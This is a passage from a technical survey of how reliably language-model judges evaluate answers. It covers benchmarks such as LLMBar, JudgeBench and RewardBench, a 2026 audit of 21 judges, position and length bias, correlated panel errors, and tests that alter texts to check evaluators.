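LLMBar shows that judges choose the wrong answer, but its pairs differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the feature that misled them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for this better by rewriting the better answer to weaken or remove one surface feature and adding the same feature to the worse answer. If the rewriting doesn't otherwise change the answers' quality, a judge that changes its choice is probably responding to that feature. A related test separates the two answers with a phrase that sounds like someone stopping to think, which may make the second answer seem more carefully reasoned.

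Formatting alone can have a large effect on LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, 57% of the time. Four of five LLM judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human rate is a useful comparison because clear formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a judge that somewhat prefers it isn't necessarily biased. The study recommends either removing formatting differences before judging or telling the judge to ignore them.

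### JudgeBench and RewardBench

JudgeBench tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. Its pairs are built from existing questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers can be checked. In the main set of 350 pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, one correct and one incorrect. Using the same model for both reduces differences in style, so a judge has to find the error. LLMBar instead uses style as a distraction, and judging many of its pairs takes little specialist knowledge.

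RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, is broader. Its pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Many of the pairs come from earlier datasets, including LLMBar, so scores on the two benchmarks are not entirely independent. A sequel, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 harder items.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined verdicts from the three most accurate judges available for each benchmark. The combined verdicts were 80% accurate on JudgeBench and 96% accurate on RewardBench. This suggests that RewardBench leaves less room for strong evaluators to improve, although it is only a rough comparison of difficulty because the panels contained different kinds of judge.

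### LLMBar scores in 2026

LLMBar remains difficult for small models. Li measured accuracies of 41% for Gemma 2 9B and 45% for Mistral 7B on the whole benchmark. Two judges trained with the method in *VERA* (2026) did better, averaging 65.0% (8 billion parameters) and 70.2% (14 billion) on the adversarial subsets. Both still scored below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached with the plain prompt in 2023.

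In principle, a judge that is usually wrong can still be useful. Li shows that, if judges make mistakes independently, one that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a user can reverse its verdicts. But the user has to know when to reverse them. ChatGPT was right on 79% of LLMBar's natural pairs and 32% of its adversarial ones, so reversing all its verdicts would cut its accuracy on the natural pairs to 21%.

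Larger models do better on LLMBar. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested several judges on all 419 pairs. Qwen3's accuracy was 46.3% with 1.7 billion parameters, 61.7% with 4 billion and 67.8% with 32 billion. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs with human preference labels, the smallest model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. A developer who relied on PandaLM to compare these two models would miss the large difference in how well they follow LLMBar's stricter standard.

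Taking the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time. A stronger judge is therefore likely to help more than several votes from a weak one.

GLM-5.1 scored highest in Yang and colleagues' test, at 90.0% (95% confidence interval 86.8% to 92.5%). When all 419 pairs count equally, GPT-4 scored about 76% in 2023 with the plain prompt and 87% with the best combination. GLM-5.1 was clearly better than GPT-4 with the plain prompt, but its lead over GPT-4 with the best combination is within the margin of error.

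Reasoning before giving a verdict now seems to help some judges. In *Judging the Judges*, it was the best strategy on LLMBar for a Claude model (87.0%), GPT-4o (76.4%) and a Llama model (70.5%), but it made almost no difference for two Gemini models. Requiring the judge to give the same verdict in both answer orders lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points, because it discarded correct verdicts. This requirement makes more sense for ordinary comparisons, where the two answers may be equally good.

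LLMBar can still separate weak judges from strong ones, but it is becoming less useful for ranking the strongest. With 419 pairs, a judge's score of 90% has a margin of error of about three points. Some of the remaining mistakes may reflect debatable labels, since the experts disagreed on 6% of the pairs they checked. Newer models may also have seen the pairs in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2023. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses LLMBar alongside JudgeBench, RewardBench and other tests, and compares judges by the conditions under which they fail instead of by a single overall score.

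## A 2026 audit of 21 judges: chance agreement, answer order and length

LLMBar tests one skill, so a judge that does well on it may still do badly on other tasks. In a June 2026 audit, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured how often each judge agreed with the gold labels, how often it repeated its verdicts, and whether the order or length of the answers influenced it.

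### Three protocols

In the *agreement protocol*, the judges gave one verdict on each pair of answers, and the researchers compared it with the gold label. The pairs came from MT-Bench (2,391 pairs, labeled with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs, in which one answer is correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs). In the *consistency protocol*, 17 of the judges evaluated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times, in both answer orders. In the *bias-audit protocol*, all 21 judged the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and the researchers examined how the verdicts related to the lengths of the answers.

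The researchers ran all the judges at temperature 0. They also turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, so some judges might do better in normal use, especially on JudgeBench's difficult questions.

Norman and colleagues first randomised the order of the answers in RewardBench, because a standard way of loading its data always puts the better answer first. Without this change, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Kappa would also be 0 for every judge, because chance agreement equals observed agreement when all the gold labels are the same.

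### Why 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.51

These are the results for nine of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
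| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.447 (10) | 0.603 (10) | 0.830 (11) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement among three balanced labels (A, B and tie), but balanced labels would not lower kappa this much. Three equally common labels give a chance agreement of one third, so 84.9% raw agreement would mean a kappa of 0.77. Two equally common labels would give 0.70, still well above the reported 0.511.

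The gap arises mainly because the 84.9% agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa evidently includes them. *Judging the Judges* counts ties in both agreement and kappa. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had called ties, and found 66.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.455. The audit reports almost the same kappa for that model, 0.447, but 82.9% agreement.

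Gemini 2.5 Pro rated only 3% of those 400 pairs as ties, so nearly every human tie counted as a mistake. A judge that never called a tie would reach a kappa of only about 0.61 on these pairs, even if it matched every human preference.

A rough calculation separates the effect of chance agreement from that of ties. With two balanced labels, correcting for chance would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% by 15 points. The other 19 points of the gap come mainly from ties. Averaged over all 21 judges, chance accounts for about 17 points and ties for about 22. JudgeBench and RewardBench have no ties among their gold labels, and the same correction explains 21 of the 24 points in the average gap on JudgeBench and 9 of the 10 on RewardBench.

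Leaving out ties raises agreement in other studies too. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge matched 72.4% of clear human preferences. When ties counted as a third verdict, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, and kappa was at most 0.28. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's two ways of judging MT-Bench, comparing answers and grading them separately, agreed 97% of the time without ties but only 70% with them.

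*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21% among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with nearly equal win rates. It concludes that discarding ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot should therefore calculate agreement and kappa on the same pairs, including ties, and report how often people and the judge each declare a tie.

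The prompt can affect kappa as much as the choice of judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4's kappa on MT-Bench rose from 0.358 to 0.522 when the prompt asked the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step, and the researcher ran the judge in both answer orders. That increase is larger than the difference in kappa between the best and worst of the audit's 21 judges.

### Measuring position bias

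To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues show each pair in both orders. A judge with no preference for either position should choose the first answer half the time, so they calculate

$$\text{position bias} = \left|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.192 means the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time, since the formula doesn't show whether a judge favored the first answer or the second.

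The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Suppose a judge flips on 20 of 100 pairs. If it chooses whichever answer comes first in all 20, its position bias is 0.10. If it chooses whichever comes first in ten of them and whichever comes second in the other ten, its position bias is zero, although its verdicts are just as unstable. In the audit, MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but flipped on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as many as Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). Some of MiniMax's flips were probably random, because it also changed its verdicts fairly often when the order stayed the same.

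The example also shows that position bias can't exceed half the flip rate if a judge always picks a winner. Of the 17 judges with both figures published, nine exceed this limit. Qwen 3 8B's published bias, for instance, is above the 0.095 that its flip rate allows. Ties may explain this. If an unbiased judge calls 20% of pairs ties and the calculation includes those pairs in the total, the first answer wins only 40% of the time and the judge appears to have a bias of 0.10. The flip rates are therefore safer evidence than the bias scores.

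### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

High test–retest reliability does not rule out position bias, since a program that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless as a judge. The audit measures reliability with Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the answer order was reversed, and its JudgeBench kappa was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and flip rates of 12.2% and 21.9%.

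Judges are more likely to repeat their verdicts at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges did so more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Answer order usually mattered more on difficult questions. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, were exceptions, with flip rates of about 2% there.

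Judges also flip more when two texts are similar in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles and could not declare ties. The summaries were all nearly the same length relative to their articles. Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. GPT-oss 120B had the lowest rate, 24%, but it flipped on only 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs in the audit.

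The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. This was the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. The researchers suggest that judges fall back on position when they detect little difference in quality.

*Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias (at most 0.04) in five judges. But it tested them on identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass just by detecting that the two texts were the same. That judge could still be biased when the answers are close but not identical.

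Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested LLM judges on six answers to the same question, all from one model. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave conflicting verdicts on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Human judges were also inconsistent, on up to a third of pairs.

### Remedies for position bias

The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of the answers. Over many comparisons, this stops a judge's preference for one position from favouring one system, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. Running each comparison in both orders requires twice as many judgments and shows which verdicts change with the order.

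A developer can then treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, as the MT-Bench researchers did. In *Judging the Judges*, this raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though the gain was statistically significant for only one of the five judges. The method is unsuitable for benchmarks like LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong.

Another option is to let the judge call a tie itself. Zarei and colleagues combined this with a prompt that has the judge consider each quality criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two answer orders by 44% to 65%. This result concerns only consistency, which a judge can improve by calling more ties, even on pairs where people see a clear difference.

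### Has verbosity bias disappeared?

Norman and colleagues measure verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In the 2023 studies they cite for contrast, length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.63. They conclude that verbosity bias no longer needs much attention in standard pairwise judging, but warn that other prompts or tasks could give different results.

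*Judging the Judges* ran a controlled test on five of the same judges and found a different result. It used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer expanded on the shorter one without adding facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

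| Judge | Correlation with length in the audit | Preference for the longer answer in *Judging the Judges* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The judges did not choose by length alone. When a good answer was paired with a copy that had more than half of it cut off, each of the five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. But three also favored padded answers, and the audit's measure did not detect this.

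The audit's calculation may have cancelled out the effect of a preference for longer answers. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and a judge always chooses the longer one. Its verdict is "first" when the longer answer comes first and "second" when it comes second. If the calculation records the length difference as +100 both times, the correlation is zero, however strong the preference. An earlier version of *Judging the Judges* confused an answer's position with its length, a related mistake that the paper later corrected.

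Norman and colleagues' description of their measure does not rule out such an error, and their results are suspiciously close to zero. Even if length had no effect, random variation over 2,391 pairs would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative. AlpacaEval's developers found that people tend to prefer longer answers, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if it usually agrees with people.

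Zarei and colleagues did find a clear correlation with the same kind of measure. Before they controlled summary length, the correlation averaged about 0.25, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer summary can cover more. They then had a program count the words in each summary and prompt the model to revise it until it was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the correlation fell to about 0.16.

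In a July 2026 study of eight Qwen and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues tested verbosity bias by adding a fixed, harmless passage to answers from LLMBar. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges seem less vulnerable to padding, but developers still have good reason to test for this bias.

### Judge rankings on different benchmarks

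A judge's rank on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its rank on another. In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between at least two of the benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise. The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench range from 0.376 to 0.511, and the judges ranked fifth and 17th differ by only 0.035. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error for each kappa at about 0.03, which makes many of the ranks unreliable.

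The differences on JudgeBench are too large to dismiss in the same way, with kappas ranging from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B can apparently predict which chatbot answer people will like, but it often fails to pick the correct answer to a difficult question. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on JudgeBench (0.606, compared with 0.309 for GPT-4o).

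Reasoning settings may also have affected the ranks. GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7, which have no restriction on reasoning listed in the published settings, rose sharply between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which ran with reasoning turned off, fell.

Yang and colleagues also found that no judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Newer versions were not reliably better. No difference between successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 was statistically significant. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant improvements were from the 1.7-billion- to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on LLMBar and the Arena sample.

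### A minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Run each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
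5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol takes few resources to run and would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B. However, it has no rule for ties, and ties caused much of the gap between agreement and kappa in the audit. The limit of 0.10 is also lenient, since it would accept a judge that chose the first answer 59% of the time. Adding the flip rate and a test with padded answers would make sense.

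Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of valid pairs, the treatment of ties, and how often the program failed to read a verdict from the judge's response. These failures matter in one of their own experiments, where two judges debated LLMBar pairs for up to three rounds. The program recorded any unreadable first verdict as "A". They did not save the raw responses, so they can't tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate. One pairing, Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1, improved by 24 points to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone.

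### Panels make the same mistakes

Panels of judges help less than their size suggests. If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would correct many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how far real judges are from this ideal with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical.

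Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on a dataset with 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may reflect debatable human labels. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes, and on RewardBench it was equivalent to 2.0. Mixing model families helped little, because errors were almost as strongly correlated between families as within them.

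Sampling several verdicts from one judge helps even less. Yang and colleagues tested this on LLMBar and estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.3. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

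A panel can still make verdicts more stable, and Feng and colleagues found that panels improved performance on their consistency tests by up to 15%. For accuracy, a single good judge may be the better choice. On RewardBench, the best of Kohli's nine judges scored 95.5%, while the majority vote scored 92.7%. But a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge. Without them, a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

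## The Judge Reliability Harness: testing evaluators on altered text

A developer can learn a lot about a judge without labelled examples or new human ratings by altering texts in known ways, because the alteration determines the expected result. In a corruption test, the developer damages a text, and the judge should give it a lower score. In an invariance test, the developer changes something that shouldn't matter, such as layout or word order, and the score should stay the same.

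Suppose a notice announces that a library will close at 5 p.m. on Friday for staff training. A correct summary is "The library closes at 5 p.m. on Friday for staff training." The damaged version changes 5 p.m. to 3 p.m., and the harmless version moves "for staff training" to the front. Three invented judges score each version out of 10:

| Version | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
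| Original | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong time | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Reason first | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Judge A passes both tests. Judge B passes the invariance test, but only because it gives every version a 9. Judge C passes the corruption test, but it deducts as many points for the harmless edit, so its lower score for the wrong time is poor evidence that it detected the mistake. The two tests work best together because each catches a failure that the other misses.

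### Synthetic errors in tests of metrics

Researchers used corruption tests on metrics before using them on LLM judges. To test translation metrics, He and colleagues took two human translations of each text, used one as the reference and damaged the other. A metric failed if the damaged translations did not score lower on average, or if the score stopped falling as the damage increased.

BERTScore failed to penalize summaries with missing endings because, as the researchers cut more from the end, recall fell but precision rose, so F1, which combines the two, did not fall. They suspect precision rose because different summaries of the same article overlap most in their opening sentences. They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1, or giving recall more weight.

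UniEval, which scores a summary by answering yes-or-no questions about it, gave real summaries an average of 0.864 but gave 0.905 to a text that merely claimed to be relevant and "a really coherent and consistent summary". ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126 on the same text, so a developer who also checked ROUGE would have caught the trick.

BLEU passed all the translation tests, although it agrees less well with human ratings than several metrics that failed some of them, so passing corruption tests doesn't prove that a metric is good. BLEU did much worse on *DEMETR*, where it missed about a fifth of the errors, probably because each example requires the metric to detect just one error in a single sentence.

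*DEMETR* also shows that metrics can detect errors without weighing them sensibly. Karpinska and colleagues compared the score drop from each error with the drop from deleting the whole translation. With every model-based metric they used, a wrong number caused a drop at most 7% as large. Repeating the last word four times caused one between 9% and 72% as large, although a reader can easily ignore the repetition. COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, scored a correct translation higher than a completely unrelated one only about half the time.

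*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a larger set, with 36,476 examples of 68 kinds of problem in 146 language pairs. A common way to make such examples is to insert one error into a perfect translation. Because real translations often contain several errors, the better translation in many *ACES* examples is imperfect too. Other examples require the metric to use the source text. In one, the German source describes a female baker, the English reference has only "the baker", and the metric must score "the female baker" above "the male baker".

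No metric did best on every kind of problem. On average, the 24 metrics scored the better translation higher about 86% of the time when the worse one left something out. The figure fell to 58% when the worse translation used too general a word, such as "vehicle" for "car", and to 54% when it was in the wrong language. KG-BERTScore, which had the highest overall score, was right only about 27% of the time on untranslated text. It compares translations with the source rather than a reference, and some of the wrong translations were exact copies of the source.

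### How the harness makes and checks its tests

These test sets took a lot of manual work, as did LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and they cover only the tasks their makers chose. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that generates tests from a developer's own data. A language model rewrites the texts, and the developer's judge then scores them. The harness includes these tests:

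- *Label flip* rewrites an answer so that it breaks the scoring rules or reverses the correct label, while keeping its topic and structure.
- *Format invariance* adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces or indents lines.
- *Paraphrase* changes the wording and sentence structure but keeps the meaning.
- *Verbosity* makes a longer and a shorter version with the same facts.
- *Stochastic stability* submits the same item several times without changes.
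- *Synthetic ordinal* generates new texts aimed at each level of a scoring scale.

To make a text that deserves, say, a 2 out of 6, the harness gives the model examples of texts that scored 2. A second model, the validator, scores the result. If the score is not 2, the harness tries again at a higher temperature, up to a set limit. To avoid near-copies, it also compares each new text with the originals and earlier attempts.

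The harness can also alter transcripts of AI agents, which is harder because a change to one message can contradict later ones. One model plans the changes and another edits the messages one at a time. A third keeps a running summary so later edits fit the earlier ones.

A person can then accept, edit or reject each altered item. In the published experiments, the reviewers left all the altered essays and chatbot answers unchanged, but they had to edit 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that the harness tried to make worse. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety restrictions of GPT-4o, the model that made the alterations. The method doesn't need human ratings, but it can still take a lot of human work.

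### Results for four judges

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the datasets concern safety: FORTRESS covers threats to national security and the public, HarmBench covers harmful content, and AgentHarm covers agents asked to do harmful tasks. The fourth, PERSUADE, consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. These are the average percentages of verdicts that matched the expected label:

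| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items, unchanged | 83 | 68 | 38 |
| Label flip | 50 | 63 | – |
| Format, three versions | 73, 83, 80 | 62, 55, 50 | 35, 53, 40 |
| Paraphrase | 58 | 72 | 60 |
| Longer version | 65 | 77 | 43 |
| Shorter version | 73 | – | 48 |
| New texts for each score | – | – | 68 |

The invariance results are easy to misread because they depend on a judge's accuracy as well as its stability. If a judge gives an essay and its reformatted copy the same wrong score, the harness counts the copy's score as a failure, even though the judge was consistent. The judge's accuracy on the unchanged items is therefore a better baseline than 100%.

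Against that baseline, the evidence that formatting disrupts judges is mixed. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes generally do more harm than changes in wording. The HarmBench results fit that conclusion, since formatting lowered agreement by 7 to 18 points and paraphrasing did not lower it. On FORTRESS, however, paraphrasing did far more harm than formatting. On PERSUADE, agreement was higher after two of the three formatting changes than on the unchanged essays, in one case by 15 points.

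The samples are also very small. Most tests on FORTRESS and PERSUADE used ten items, so one verdict changes a judge's result by ten percentage points. A judge that gets eight of ten right has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

PERSUADE's low percentages also reflect a strict standard, because a score of 4 counts as wrong if the expected score is 5. On the unchanged essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the expected scores but were off by 0.9 points on average. A developer could therefore use Claude to rank these essays but could not rely on its exact scores.

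The judges scored the artificial essays more accurately than the unchanged student essays, with average errors of 0.2 to 0.5 points on the former and 0.4 to 1.1 points on the latter. Texts written to deserve a particular score may show its typical features more clearly than students' essays do. A language model had also checked the artificial essays' scores, and the judges' scores may be closer to another model's than to the dataset's own. In either case, good results on artificial texts can overstate a judge's accuracy on real ones.

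On AgentHarm, the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Opus detected the violation in 11 of 16 worsened transcripts and accepted 15 of 16 improved ones. Gemini detected 14 violations but accepted only 12 improved transcripts. The cheapest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, tied with GPT-4o for the best result on AgentHarm and had the highest average on FORTRESS and HarmBench. There were too few items to justify choosing Llama on these results, but they are a reason to include cheap models in a comparison.

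### Mistakes by the altering model

A judge may fail a corruption test because the altered text is flawed. The judges detected only half of the flipped labels on FORTRESS. They may have missed real violations, or GPT-4o mini, which altered the texts, may have failed to write clear ones. Gemini 3 Pro checked the altered texts, but when it returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own work instead.

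*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of scoring rubrics, had the same difficulty. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a rubric and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both. The verdict changed in the intended direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the opposite direction in 17.8%. The researchers had inspected the pairs by hand, so the errors more likely came from the judge than from the answers. Both models are small, however, and the result may not apply to stronger ones.

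*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test results depend on the model that alters the text. It tested three judges on items altered by Qwen 3.8 Max and by Kimi K3. Switching between the two changed a judge's detection rate for damaged items by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but its invariance test results by only 0.5. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49% of the damage by Qwen and 68% of the damage by Kimi. Detection rates are therefore comparable only between judges tested on the same altered items.

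*MAWILE* also alters the judge's prompt, the scoring rubric and the user's question. For example, it can add a requirement to the question without changing the answer, which should lower the score. It doesn't use damage tests on judges that compare two answers, because an answer that was much better than the other may still be better after the damage.

Hassell and colleagues also ran the unaltered items several times to separate the effect of an alteration from random variation. DeepSeek's scores on MT-Bench conversations changed by more than a point in 4.0% of these repeats, but in 15.9% of cases when the rubric's criteria were reordered. One answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. On pairs of answers based on web searches, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4% of its verdicts on unaltered repeats, but about 15% after harmless alterations.

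On MT-Bench, Gemma resembled the invented Judge B. It changed its score after fewer than 3% of the harmless alterations, the lowest rate of the three judges, but it also detected the least damage, about half. A judge can also be accurate on ordinary texts and still miss damage. DeepSeek graded 98% of the original mathematics answers correctly, but its detection rates on the damaged ones were far lower.

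Whether a change to the text is harmless depends on the judge's criteria. The planning model in *MAWILE* left out changes in length for one rubric because the rubric rewarded depth, and testing them would have penalised the judge for following its instructions.

For some kinds of damage, simple rules can replace the model that alters the text. *BabelJudge* (2026) cuts sentences from the end of a text, shuffles them, changes numbers, removes names, or pads the text with repeated sentences. The same code works in many languages. But rules can also produce faulty examples. *ACES* used a dictionary to replace nouns with more general or more specific terms, and one example treats "John's male offspring" as a mistranslation of "John's son", although the phrase is clumsy but means the same thing.

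*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and it alters the documents instead of the answer. A model changes one fact, such as a date, everywhere it appears in the documents, which makes a correct answer wrong without changing its wording. An evaluator therefore can't detect the error from awkward edits to the answer. Each item must pass five checks, including one that the changed fact affects the answer.

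Even well-made alterations test only for errors that someone thought to include. He et al. acknowledge that their synthetic errors cover real ones poorly. Hassell et al. add that a judge can be stable under every alteration and still apply the wrong standard, which only labelled examples can reveal.

### Two identical answers

The simplest invariance test asks a judge to compare two identical copies of an answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) say a judge has "dark current" if it picks a winner. The term comes from the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

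They tested two judges on 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, each judge compared the good answer with an identical copy and, separately, with a bad answer of similar length. Under a neutral prompt, the judge was told to pick the better answer, or declare a tie if the two were about equal. Under a strict prompt, it could pick a winner only if one answer had "a material quality advantage".

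| Judge and prompt | Winner picked between copies | Good answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

To pass the identical-answer check, a judge had to show with 95% confidence that it picks a winner between copies less than 5% of the time. Zero failures in 102 tries do not prove a rate of zero. The upper limit p is the rate at which a run of 102 successes would still happen 5% of the time:

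$$(1-p)^{102} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.029$$

All four combinations therefore passed. To count as useful, a judge also needed a lower bound of at least 75% on how often it chose the good answer. Both judges met this requirement with the neutral prompt and failed it with the strict one, though Qwen3.6 missed by only half a percentage point.

A judge that called every pair a tie would pass the identical-answer check but be useless. The strict prompt made Qwen2.5 call more ties on the real pairs, up from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. On these figures, the strict prompt is the better choice if a tie does less than about a quarter as much harm as a wrong verdict.

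Usami and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran the same questions on gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt. The judge was useful enough but picked a winner between copies in 2 of 102 cases. That failure rate is only 2%, but its upper limit is 6%, above the 5% allowed, so the judge did not pass. Its true rate could still be 5% or lower, and a larger sample might have let the judge pass.

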